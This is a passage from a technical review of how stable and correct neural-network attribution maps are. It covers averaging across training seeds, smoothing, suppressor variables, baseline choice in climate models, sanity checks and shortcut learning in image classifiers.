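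Krell and colleagues also tested whether the networks or the attribution methods caused the spread. They set random groups of 50 cells to zero and checked whether the output changed as much as the cells' scores implied. The scores passed this check about equally well at all levels of correlation, so the maps probably described their networks, and the networks had learned different functions. Running SHAP on whole blocks of cells gave almost the same result as adding up the scores of single cells, which is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The true outcome has no interactions between cells, and the two calculations must agree for any function without interactions.

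*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) held the network fixed and found, by contrast, that explanations generally became less faithful as the inputs became more correlated. LIME lost up to about 90% of its score at a correlation of 0.99. Krell and colleagues left LIME out of their analysis because its maps had practically no agreement with the truth.

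Some of the conflict may come from different definitions of a correct score when inputs are correlated. One version of the Shapley value replaces a hidden input with its expected value given the visible inputs, rather than with a baseline. In the two-cell example with both cells at 1 °C, revealing either cell raises the expected output from 0 to 2, and revealing the other then adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each cell scores 1. The scores are the same for every perfect model, including (2, 0), which ignores cell 2. Such a map is stable because it depends only on the model's behaviour on real data, but it cannot show which cell the model uses.

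In the ocean experiment, the more closely the networks' maps agreed with each other, the more closely they tended to match the truth. Krell and colleagues suggest that scientists, who never know the true contributions, could use agreement between networks as a rough guide to accuracy. But this agreement can reveal only errors that differ between networks. If all the errors were independent, the maps should match the truth better than they match each other. For example, a correlation of 0.49 between networks would go with one of 0.70 with the truth. Krell and colleagues describe the two sets of correlations as similar, which hints that the networks also shared some errors that comparing their maps would not reveal.

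### The arithmetic of averaging

If the noise in the networks' maps is independent, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ maps has noise of only $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so

$$\mathrm{SNR}_n = \sqrt{n}\;\mathrm{SNR}_1.$$

Averaging over 30 networks therefore raises the ratio for gradient maps from 0.59 to $0.59\times\sqrt{30}\approx 3.2$. The measured 0.59 contains a little noise that looks like signal, and subtracting it lowers the ratio to 0.56 for single maps and 3.1 for the average. If two laboratories each averaged 30 maps, the cosine similarity between their averages would be about 0.91, compared with 0.26 for two single maps.

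Turning the formula around gives the number of networks that each laboratory would need:

| Method, with its ratio for one ResNet18 | Similarity of two single maps | Networks for a similarity of 0.90 | Networks for 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, 0.39 | 0.13 | 60 | 651 |
| Gradient, 0.59 | 0.26 | 26 | 285 |
| LIME, 1.00 | 0.50 | 9 | 99 |
| Top-layer Grad-CAM, 2.36 | 0.85 | 2 | 18 |

Averaging maps over seeds doesn't remove the effects of the architecture or of chance patterns in a shared training set, so the formula includes both in the signal.

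In the two-cell model, a run ends at $(1 + d/2,\; 1 - d/2)$, where $d$ is the first starting weight minus the second. Software normally draws starting weights symmetrically around zero, so $d$ averages out and the mean map is (1, 1), the same as with a weight penalty. If a programmer drew the first weight from a range centred on 1, the mean map would be (1.5, 0.5), and it would be just as stable. Where the data don't determine a slope, averaging over seeds removes the variation between runs, but the result still depends partly on how the software draws the starting weights.

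### Ensembles and cheaper substitutes

For several methods, an averaged map is also the exact map of a real model. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla\Big(\frac1n\sum_k f_k\Big) = \frac1n\sum_k \nabla f_k.$$

The same holds for input times gradient, and for integrated gradients, occlusion and exact SHAP with a fixed baseline. With these methods, a scientist who forecasts with the mean output of 30 networks can use the average of their maps to explain that forecast. This does not work for Grad-CAM, because it sets negative values to zero separately in each network.

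The ensembles that Black and colleagues propose take a vote instead, and give no answer when the vote is too close. With ten networks and their 5% significance level, at least nine must agree if the votes fall on two labels. Five networks can never give an answer, because even a unanimous vote would happen by chance 6.25% of the time. For 57% of the German credit applicants, at least two single networks gave conflicting labels. No applicant received conflicting labels from ensembles of ten or more, but ensembles of ten gave no answer for 29% of applicants. The maps also became more alike as the ensembles grew. Some of the extra stability from giving no answer comes from leaving out the cases on which the networks disagree.

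Training dozens of networks is expensive, so Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, looked for ways to get more out of each one. One method adds random noise to the weights or biases of a trained network's first layer many times and averages the resulting copies. The other relies on the finding that a curved path of nearly constant error often connects two trained networks in the space of weights. If $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are the weights of the two networks, the path is

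$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\,\omega_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2\,\omega_2, \qquad 0\le t\le 1,$$

and training chooses the bend $\theta$ so that networks along the path also predict well. Every point on it is then a further member for the ensemble.

They trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets and counted how often two ensembles had the same top five inputs with the same signs. On a home-equity loan dataset with 23 inputs, two single networks almost never agreed. Ordinary ensembles needed 12 networks each to agree about 40% of the time, while ensembles that combined both shortcuts needed two. On the income data, combining the shortcuts reduced the number of networks needed for 60% agreement from 20 to four.

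The gains varied. On a credit-default table with 90 inputs, SmoothGrad maps from combined ensembles of four networks matched completely in their top five inputs only 11% of the time, up from 4% for ordinary ensembles. For SHAP on the German credit data, the combined method did no better than ordinary averaging (27% for both). Ley and colleagues left out weight decay and dropout because these could narrow the range of explanations, so maps from networks trained in the usual way may differ less to begin with.

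Agreement between maps could keep rising as more weight noise was added, even as accuracy fell. Tuning the noise for stability alone would therefore produce consistent maps of a worse model. Ley and colleagues avoided this by accepting at most a 1% loss of accuracy.

Noisy copies cannot fully replace new training runs, because all the copies of one network inherit whatever that network relies on. If copies of the same network share a fraction $c$ of their noise, then averaging $m$ copies of each of $n$ networks leaves a variance of

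$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(c + \frac{1-c}{m}\Big),$$

which cannot fall below $c\,\sigma^2/n$ however many copies there are. Copies therefore help most when the disagreement comes from small local differences. A network that relies on the North Pacific will have no copies that rely on the tropics.

Researchers can also average weights during a single run. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) found that on average 40% to 60% of the words that mattered most to a text classifier changed with the seed. As a remedy, they kept a running average of the weights over all training steps and restarted each pass through the data from that average. This reduced the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds by 72% on average, but that is little evidence of how stable the maps are.

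### Smoothing one network

SmoothGrad needs only one trained network. Averaging its gradient over inputs with added random noise $z$ is the same as taking the gradient of a blurred version of the network:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla f(x+z)\big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[f(x+z)\big].$$

Smoothing removes ripples that are narrower than the noise. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 would reduce the slopes of the earlier ripple, $0.001\sin(1000x)$, from as much as 1 to less than 0.00001. The two-cell model has constant slopes of 1.5 and 0.5, which smoothing doesn't change. So smoothing can remove one cause of disagreement, but models can still rely on either of two correlated inputs.

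Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, proved upper limits on how much a smoothed map can change when one training example changes, and on how far it can be from the unsmoothed map. Under certain assumptions about training, the first limit falls as the noise level $s$ rises. The second limit rises in proportion to $s\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of pixels.

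They also trained two copies of ResNet50, each on a different half of a million photographs, and compared several ready-made networks of different designs. The table gives the Jaccard similarity between the 500 brightest pixels in two networks' maps. Swin-T is a transformer, a newer type of image network.

| Networks compared | Method | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet50s, different photographs | Gradient | 0.061 | 0.122 |
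| Two ResNet50s, different photographs | Integrated gradients | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Two ResNet50s, different photographs | Grad-CAM | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | Gradient | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | Integrated gradients | 0.031 | 0.088 |

Smoothing doubled the similarity of the gradient maps to 0.122, which means that two maps still shared only about 22% of their brightest pixels. The structural similarity of the Grad-CAM maps fell slightly, from 0.872 to 0.846, because smoothing sometimes changed one network's map a lot and the other's very little.

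Ye and Farnia argue that debugging a network requires fidelity, meaning closeness to the unsmoothed map, while learning about a phenomenon requires stability. But stability alone can't determine how much to smooth, because their bound on instability falls to zero as the smoothing noise grows, and a blank map would also be perfectly stable. The size of the measurement error in the inputs is probably a better guide, because a network's response to differences smaller than that error can hardly reflect the phenomenon.

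### Grouping inputs and penalising weights

Every perfect two-cell model gives the two cells a combined weight of 2, so adding the scores of correlated inputs removes the disagreement without averaging over networks. In the experiment of Krell and colleagues, combining the cells into two-by-two blocks brought the maps substantially closer to the truth, often most where correlations were strong, so most of the disagreement was evidently between close neighbours. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) reports that, on artificial data with three blocks of correlated inputs, both SHAP and the paper's own method ranked the blocks correctly after averaging within blocks, though ranking three blocks is an easy test.

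After inputs are grouped, the map can't show which member of a group matters. This is a small loss if the claim is about the tropical Pacific as a whole, but a serious one if the correlated inputs are the tropical Pacific and the North Pacific, since the scientist usually wants to tell these apart. Square blocks can't handle correlations between such distant regions. A group's total can also hide large opposing effects. For example, the weights (101, −99) have the same sum as (1, 1), but a model with weights (101, −99) would fail badly as soon as the two cells differed slightly.

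How the analyst groups the inputs also affects the result. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* examined FogNet, a network that forecasts coastal fog, and found that explanations of the network depended heavily on the grouping. Some groupings even led to opposite descriptions of it. Krell and colleagues recommend comparing several groupings, because an analyst asks a different question about the model with each one.

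Weight penalties give linear models a single solution, but deep networks still have many. Ye and Farnia trained ResNet50s with a weight penalty on separate photographs, and the networks' unsmoothed gradient maps still shared few of their brightest pixels. It's unclear how much worse the agreement would have been without the penalty.

Penalties, averaging over seeds and the Shapley value that fills in hidden inputs all give (1, 1) in the two-cell example. They all split credit evenly because nothing in the data favours either cell, so their agreement does not confirm that (1, 1) is the correct map. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) proposes a way to stabilise explanations of models built from many small decision trees, and tests it on data where the "true" importance is equal within each correlated group. The paper acknowledges that equal credit is a convention, that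 a model which uses only one of two correlated inputs has its own legitimate map, and that its method spreads credit evenly by design.

### When the runs follow different strategies

Suppose half of the two-cell networks end at (2, 0) and half at (0, 2). The average map is (1, 1), which describes none of them.

The average does describe the ensemble, and the ensemble is not a worse model. For squared error,

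$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_k f_k - y\Big)^2 \le \frac1n\sum_k (f_k-y)^2,$$

so the averaged forecast is at least as accurate as its members are on average. But someone who wants to know why a single network made a forecast still needs that network's own map.

The average is easier to defend when the claim is about the data. Both cells carry information about the outcome, and a reader who saw only the map (2, 0) would wrongly conclude that cell 2 carries none. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, the average is a poor audit of any one model but may be a reasonable step towards scientific inference.

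Averaging is still ambiguous, because two different cases can give the same average map. In the first case, either of the two cells is enough for a perfect forecast, and the individual maps range from (2, 0) to (0, 2) but average to (1, 1). In the second, $y = x_1 + x_2$ and the inputs are independent, so every well-trained network has the weights (1, 1), and so does the average. A scientist could discard either cell without losing accuracy in the first case but needs both in the second. Only the individual maps, which vary in the first case and agree in the second, show this difference.

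This is a good reason to follow the advice of Apicella and colleagues and publish the standard deviation between networks along with the average. Publishing the standard error of the average instead would make the networks appear to agree far better than they do, because with 30 networks the standard error is about 5.5 times smaller than the standard deviation.

Neither the standard deviation nor the average similarity shows whether the networks form separate groups. If half the networks have the map (2, 0) and half have (0, 2), about half of all pairs have a cosine similarity of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average is about 0.5. The average would be the same if every pair had a similarity of 0.5, but there would be no groups. A histogram of the similarities distinguishes these cases. If it has two peaks, the researchers should cluster the maps and publish the average map for each cluster,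 along with the number of networks in it and their accuracy.

Correlating the scores of different regions across the networks would also show which distant regions should be grouped together rather than placed in separate blocks of a square grid. If the North Pacific scores high mainly in networks where the tropics score low, the two regions are probably substitutes for each other.

Finding a rare strategy requires training many networks. If one run in ten relies on a different region, there is a 35% chance that none of ten networks will use that strategy. The chance falls to 11% with 21 networks, the number Barnes and colleagues trained for their year-prediction study, and below 5% with 29. Once two clusters have appeared, the most informative months are those in which the regions they rely on imply different outcomes, for example when a warm tropical Pacific coincides with a North Pacific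 pattern that usually accompanies a cold one. If one cluster forecasts those months better, the data support its strategy over the other, and averaging the two clusters would have hidden that difference.

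## Stable maps can still be wrong

Averaging attribution maps over re-trained networks removes only the errors that differ between networks. An error shared by every map survives the averaging and makes the maps agree more closely. An extreme example is an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. Its output depends only on the image, so if it were used as an attribution method, its maps would agree perfectly across seeds, architectures and training sets but contain no information about any network.

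### Maps that hardly depend on the network

Some real attribution methods come close to this. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* compared maps from a trained image classifier with an edge detector's output and found several strikingly similar. Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the closest matches. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every layer on the way back to the input. Its maps hardly changed when random numbers replaced the network's weights, whereas maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM did change.

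The researchers also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess on new images, because the shuffled labels had nothing to do with the images. Maps that explain how images relate to their labels should look very different for such a network than for one trained on the true labels. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps did, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit. Integrated gradients and input times gradient also kept the digit's outline, although many scores changed sign.

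Multiplying gradients by the image is enough to make attribution maps look alike. Suppose a fifth of the pixels are white (value 1) and the rest are black (value 0). If two networks have unrelated random gradients, the correlation between their maps is zero for signed scores but about 0.58 for absolute values.

Edges can appear even without this multiplication. One example is a network that slides a single 3×3-pixel filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the neighbouring positions where the result was positive. In a uniform area these positions are the same for every pixel, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge they change, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter is random.

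*Feature salience* (2026) tested how much this matters for trained networks. It used three versions of an image classification task, one without watermarks, one with translucent watermarks that depended on the class, and one with translucent watermarks unrelated to the class. The attribution methods behaved much like edge filters, and they gave the watermarks far less importance when small input values represented bright areas. A baseline of zero could explain this drop, since a white watermark coded as zero cannot receive a contribution. Re-training would not reveal the problem, because every network would receive the same image in the same coding.

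### How the tests can mislead

Whether a method passes the weight-randomisation test can also be a poor guide to the quality of its maps. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared the test with an occlusion test, which blurs parts of the image and checks whether the output changes most where the scores are highest. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP did badly on the randomisation test but clearly beat the gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients on the occlusion test.

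One reason is that noisy maps do well on the randomisation test. The test counts low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation as a success, and Binder and colleagues proved that a map unrelated to the original has close to the lowest expected SSIM. A method that drew random numbers for every map would therefore pass easily. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do well. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights add to this by making the network less smooth.

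The test also leaves much of the network intact. It usually randomises the top layers first, so the lower layers initially keep their trained weights. If those lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Some architectures also have connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged, so randomising that layer may barely change the network's output, in which case a faithful map should barely change either. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers in one such network, its outputs for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones.

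The choice of images matters too. In a photograph of a single bird, almost any network's map is likely to mark the bird. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with two objects and trained separate networks to identify one or the other. The maps marked the object that determined the label and looked different from those of an untrained network. Guided Backpropagation passed this test as well as the plain gradient did, so its earlier failure may be partly due to the photographs used.

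Its success on occlusion is weaker evidence in its favour. A network that recognises objects by their outlines will perform worse when those outlines are blurred, so an edge detector might also do well. The test with two objects is harder to pass by accident, because an edge detector would mark both. Climate scientists could run a similar test by training one architecture to forecast the weather in two cities from the same ocean maps. If the tropical Pacific dominated the attribution map even for a city whose weather it hardly affects, its prominence in the other city's map would be poor evidence that the network had learned a physical mechanism.

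### An input that only cancels noise

Even a perfectly faithful map can mislead a scientist. Suppose the outcome is a signal $s$, and a model has two inputs:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n,$$

where the noise $n$ is independent of the signal. The first input might be the temperature of an ocean region that contains a slow, predictive signal as well as random weather, and the second a nearby region with only the weather. The best model is

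$$f = x_1 - x_2 = s,$$

which predicts perfectly. Unlike the two identical ocean cells, these inputs differ, so the data determine both weights. Every training run that converges ends at (1, −1), and the maps are perfectly stable.

With a variance of 1 for the signal and 4 for the noise, the two inputs compare as follows:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1 | −1 |
| Typical size of the contribution (standard deviation) | 2.24 | 2.00 |
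| Mean squared error after setting the input to zero | 5 | 4 |
| Correlation with the outcome | 0.45 | 0 |

By itself, the variable $x_2$ has no relationship to the outcome, but by every measure of what the model does, it matters almost as much as $x_1$. It is a suppressor variable, useful only because it removes noise from $x_1$. Alone, $x_1$ explains 20% of the variance in the outcome, and with $x_2$ it explains all of it.

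Suppressors are probably common. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model might use age to correct for this. A map would show age as important, and a doctor might conclude either that age contributes to the disease or that the model is faulty. In photographs, lighting and weather can also be suppressors.

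A suppressor can even have the higher score. Wilming et al. (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe cases in which its weight is more than twice that of the informative input. In their example, the noise in the two inputs has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$, and the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

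$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

If $c = 0.9$ and $s_1$ is 2.5 times $s_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.25 times that of the informative input. Maps of contributions are less extreme. In this example, the suppressor's typical contribution is always smaller than the informative input's, though it can come close.

Methods that credit suppressors include the gradient, integrated gradients, LRP, LIME and the usual forms of SHAP. The version of the Shapley value that fills in hidden inputs with their expected values also credits them. In the example above, it gives $x_2$ a typical score about 70% as large as that of $x_1$. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular methods performed poorly on artificial data because they credited suppressors, even though the task was linear.

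Occlusion tests can't detect the mistake. Setting $x_2$ to zero ruins the predictions, so a map that gives it a high score is correctly judged faithful. Haufe and colleagues argue from this that the usual faithfulness measures have the same limitation as the attribution methods. Both treat the inputs as if they were independent and don't account for the process that produced the data.

### What would make a map correct

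Haufe and colleagues trace the problem to researchers designing an algorithm first, then looking for uses, and meanwhile letting its output define importance. They want researchers to first state what a user needs to know as a mathematical problem, then design a method to solve it and test that method on data with known answers. A regulator who asks whether a hiring model treats women unfairly needs different information from a programmer who wants to delete unused inputs, and no single map can give both.

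They propose one criterion, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives a non-zero score to an input $x_j$ only when $x_j$ and the outcome $y$ are statistically dependent:

$$x_j \text{ has a non-zero score} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y.$$

Haufe and colleagues consider it necessary, though not sufficient, for scientific discovery that an attribution method give a score of zero to any input that has no relationship to the outcome by itself. That seems too strict for inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each +1 or −1 at random and the outcome is their product. Neither input is related to the outcome by itself, so both would have to score zero, yet together they determine it completely. Haufe and colleagues mention unknown interactions between genes as something scientists hope to find with attribution methods. Their criterion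 suits claims that a region carries information by itself, but claims about interactions require a criterion that applies to groups of inputs.

The Pattern method satisfies the criterion in simple cases. It scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. For the model $x_1 - x_2$, this covariance is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so the suppressor disappears from the map. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends Pattern to single predictions by nonlinear models. Its method, PatternLocal, fits a linear approximation near the input and converts its weights into scores like Pattern's. On the XAI-TRIS benchmark, PatternLocal assigned less importance to irrelevant inputs than the other methods tested.

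Pattern shows which inputs carry information, but it doesn't show which ones the model uses, as the ordinary map does. In the model of two identical ocean cells with weights (2, 0), Pattern gives both cells the same score, although the model ignores the second. If the instrument that measures the first cell broke and recorded only zeros, the model's forecasts would become useless, so an engineer needs the ordinary map. Pattern is more useful to a scientist who wants to know where the signal comes from.

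### Maps of known contributions

Artificial data let researchers check attribution maps against a known answer. In the synthetic climate benchmark of Mamalakis and colleagues, each of the 458 ocean cells contributed to the outcome through its own curve, made of straight segments with random slopes, so the effects of warming and cooling could differ in size. A network trained on these data explained 99% of the variance in the outcome on test data.

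The best methods' maps had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions, but errors in the methods don't necessarily explain why it was below 1. Mamalakis and colleagues compared the maps with the function that generated the data, which the network only approximated. They also fitted a linear regression, which explained 65% of the variance. For a linear model, input times gradient gives the exact contributions from a zero baseline. The regression's map still had an average correlation of only about 0.55 with the truth, entirely because the regression differed from the true function. The network's maps may be inaccurate for the same reason, at least in part.

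The agreement between the four best methods is also weaker evidence than it seems. Input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and basic LRP all multiply the input by some version of the gradient, and for networks like this one, input times gradient and basic LRP are equivalent. Comparing the maps won't expose any weakness that all four methods share.

One popular variant of LRP has a fault that re-training would not reveal. It passes relevance back only through positive signals, so every score in a map has the same sign as the prediction. In one test case, the Atlantic's true contributions were negative, but the map showed the whole ocean as positive. The variant marked many important regions, whether they raised or lowered the outcome. The fault is built into the method, so maps from any number of re-trained networks would share it.

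The LRP rules that Toms and colleagues used for their El Niño classifier also don't preserve the sign of each input's contribution, so high relevance in the North Pacific can't show whether warm water there made the network's answer more or less likely.

### The question that a baseline sets

A contribution map can also be accurate for a question the researcher did not mean to ask. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, demonstrated this with 80 simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100. They trained a small network to take one simulation's temperature map for a given year and predict the global temperature averaged over all 80. Averaging over the simulations removes random variation such as El Niño, so the network had to ignore that variation in its input. Its predictions were off by about 0.07 °C on average.

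For one simulation's map of 2022, the network predicted 15.4 °C. The team explained this prediction with integrated gradients and a version of SHAP. In both methods, the scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the input $x$ and for the baseline $x'$:

$$\sum_i R_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

The two methods gave almost identical maps when they had the same baseline, but changing the baseline changed the maps completely:

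| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Sum of the scores | Where the scores were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | About 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Land and mid-latitude oceans, including the Himalayas |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | The Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America and the same two oceans |

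The average of 1850–1880 is a sensible baseline for asking which regions led the network to place 2022 at 1.3 °C above that period. With 2025 as the baseline, the tropical Pacific received little attribution, even though it was very different in that year because of a strong ENSO pattern. Mamalakis and colleagues reasonably infer that the network had learned to disregard ENSO, since a large change in the input that contributes little implies a weak response.

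The map for the zero baseline is harder to interpret. They take it as a sign that the network has learned that heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the planet above 0 °C. But the map also depends on the temperature scale. In a linear model that averages a tropical cell at 27 °C and an Arctic cell at −13 °C, the cells contribute 13.5 °C and −6.5 °C relative to a baseline of 0 °C. In kelvin, with a baseline of 0 K, they contribute 150 K and 130 K, and the tropics hardly stand out. At least some of the tropical pattern may therefore come from the Celsius scale placing zero at the freezing point of water. A baseline of past temperatures avoids this problem because temperature differences are the same on both scales.

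Input times gradient and basic LRP use a fixed baseline of zero. When the inputs are temperature anomalies, both methods therefore give a score of zero to any region at its normal temperature, even if the forecast depends on that region being normal. For example, a network might forecast an ordinary winter because the tropical Pacific is neither warm nor cold. The attribution map would leave the tropical Pacific blank, as would the maps of all networks trained from other seeds.

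### Checking a network against the Lorenz equations

The Lorenz-63 system that Higgs and colleagues used has the interactions between inputs that the synthetic benchmark lacks. Its three variables change according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28-z)-y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

The state of the system moves around two lobes shaped like a butterfly's wings. Within a lobe, small disturbances usually stay small, but in the region between the lobes they can send the system into the other lobe. The network had three hidden layers and predicted the state 25 time steps ahead.

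Because the equations are known, a computer can calculate how much a small change in each variable now would change each variable later. These nine slopes form a matrix $J$, which needs no network. Higgs and colleagues constructed three references from it, one for each family of attribution methods:

| Methods | Score that the physics implies for input $i$ and output $o$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $J_{oi}$ |
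| Input times gradient, LRP | $J_{oi}$ times the current value of input $i$ |
| Integrated gradients, SHAP | The average of $J_{oi}$ on a straight line from the baseline, times the distance of input $i$ from the baseline |

Each family agreed best with its own reference. The sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference (except for the LRP variant that uses only positive signals) and at 0.19 to 0.33 with the wrong one. The signs differed less between references, agreeing 90% to 100% of the time with the matching one and 65% to 76% with another. A scientist who tests a map against the wrong kind of reference could therefore reject a good method.

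The finding that the network's responses agreed least with the physics where its forecasts were best comes from relating both to a measure of how unevenly the system stretches disturbances in different directions. For six of the seven methods, disagreement with the matching reference fell as unevenness rose (rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80). Forecast errors rose only weakly with unevenness (0.23). The pattern is therefore a tendency, and a good forecast for a particular state is not a strong sign that the network's responses there are wrong.

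The way disagreement was measured may explain some of this. The measure uses the angle between the network's scores and the true slopes, and an error of a given size changes the direction of small slopes more than that of large ones. Suppose the true slopes have a combined length of 5 in the corridor and 0.5 in a lobe, and the network's slopes are off by 0.3 at a right angle in both places. The disagreement is then about 0.002 in the corridor and 0.14 in the lobe. The network's gradients were in fact weaker in the lobes. Its absolute error may have been about the same everywhere, but a map from a lobe would still be a poor guide to which variable matters most there.

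Higgs and colleagues describe only one network, so their experiment can't show whether comparing re-trained networks would have exposed the wrong responses. If the errors differ from seed to seed, comparing the maps would reveal them. If the architecture or the training data push every network towards the same wrong slopes, the maps would be both stable and wrong. The network is small enough that training another thirty would take little compute.

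For full-scale weather models, the nearest equivalent of $J$ comes from physics-based forecasting models, which are themselves approximate. Higgs and colleagues review two comparisons that had opposite outcomes. For the storm Xynthia, Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that an AI model and a physics-based one were sensitive to the same narrow band of moisture. Tian and colleagues (2026) found that another AI model, GraphCast, overestimated the effect of moisture tenfold and lacked the sensitivity to upwind conditions that physics predicts. The gradients they computed for GraphCast were numerically exact, so the map was faithful to the model, and the model's response itself looked unphysical.

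### Ranking methods for climate data

Most climate problems have neither known contributions nor exact equations, so scientists must choose a method by other criteria. *Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) evaluates and ranks methods for climate science to guide this choice. Its criteria include robustness, meaning that a small change to the input should change the map only slightly, and faithfulness, meaning that changing the inputs with high scores should affect the prediction most.

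Higgs and colleagues question whether robustness or faithfulness is a suitable criterion for physical systems. Near a tipping point, or in the corridor between the Lorenz lobes, a tiny disturbance can change what happens next. A good map should change there too, so ranking methods by robustness could penalise one that correctly reflects the change. Faithfulness tests usually change some inputs while holding the rest fixed, which can produce combinations of wind, pressure and temperature that never occur together. Higgs and colleagues suggest changing whole groups of physically connected variables instead.

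That would make the tests more realistic, but robustness and faithfulness would still describe one trained network. Measuring them requires neither a second training run nor any knowledge of how the inputs relate to the outcome. The gradient map of $x_1 - x_2$ would do very well on both. It is the same for all values of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so disturbing them cannot change it, and the prediction depends on both just as strongly as the map shows. A scientist who chose the gradient for these qualities would still see a region of pure noise marked as strongly as the region that contains the signal.

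## Whether a map can tell a mechanism from a shortcut

A map that highlights the tropical Pacific is evidence that a network has learned how El Niño works only if a network that relied on a shortcut would produce a different map. Sometimes a shortcut does produce a different map, and the best-known case involves photographs of horses.

### Shortcuts that maps exposed

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique based on statistics of an image's local features. Both recognised horses well. LRP maps for the network marked the horse and rider, but for some pictures the Fisher vector maps marked mostly the lower left corner, where a line of text gave the picture's source.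 About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that it was distinctive of horses.

The team then edited the pictures. Removing the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's response to horses but hardly changed the network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from car to horse. The maps suggested where to look, but the team needed the edits to show that the tag could decide the answer. Researchers call this reliance on a shortcut a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but relied on its questioners' facial expressions, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts.

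The neural network also used a shortcut. It recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that software had added to make the pictures square, which was usually plain blue for pictures of the sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it only after a clustering method grouped similar maps, and confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the output. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, propose a similar method for sound. Their software extracts the segments that explain a classifier's decisions, describes them in words and lists recurring concepts for people to check.

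Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that accurately detected the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. Their 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. The networks could therefore use any systematic difference between the two sources as a shortcut.

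The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also often marked the image edges, the shoulders and the letters that show which side of the patient is which. DeGrave and colleagues had three further kinds of evidence:

- On X-rays from Spanish hospitals, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Simpler models had the same problem. It also remained when the team counted only cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.
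- Exchanging the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative one by about a million, and divided the odds for the positive one by about 280. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only four had a larger effect on the negative X-ray and none did on the positive one.
- Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image multiplied the predicted odds by about 700.

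The drop in performance alone would be ambiguous, because a network that reads lungs correctly may also do worse on images from unfamiliar machines. The edits are more direct evidence, but their effect sizes come from individual X-rays, so they show that a marker can shift a prediction but not how often it does.

Good performance at a new hospital wouldn't have shown that the networks weren't relying on shortcuts either. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positioning differed between positive and negative X-rays in the Spanish data too, so a network could use this difference and still pass the test.

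### Planted shortcuts

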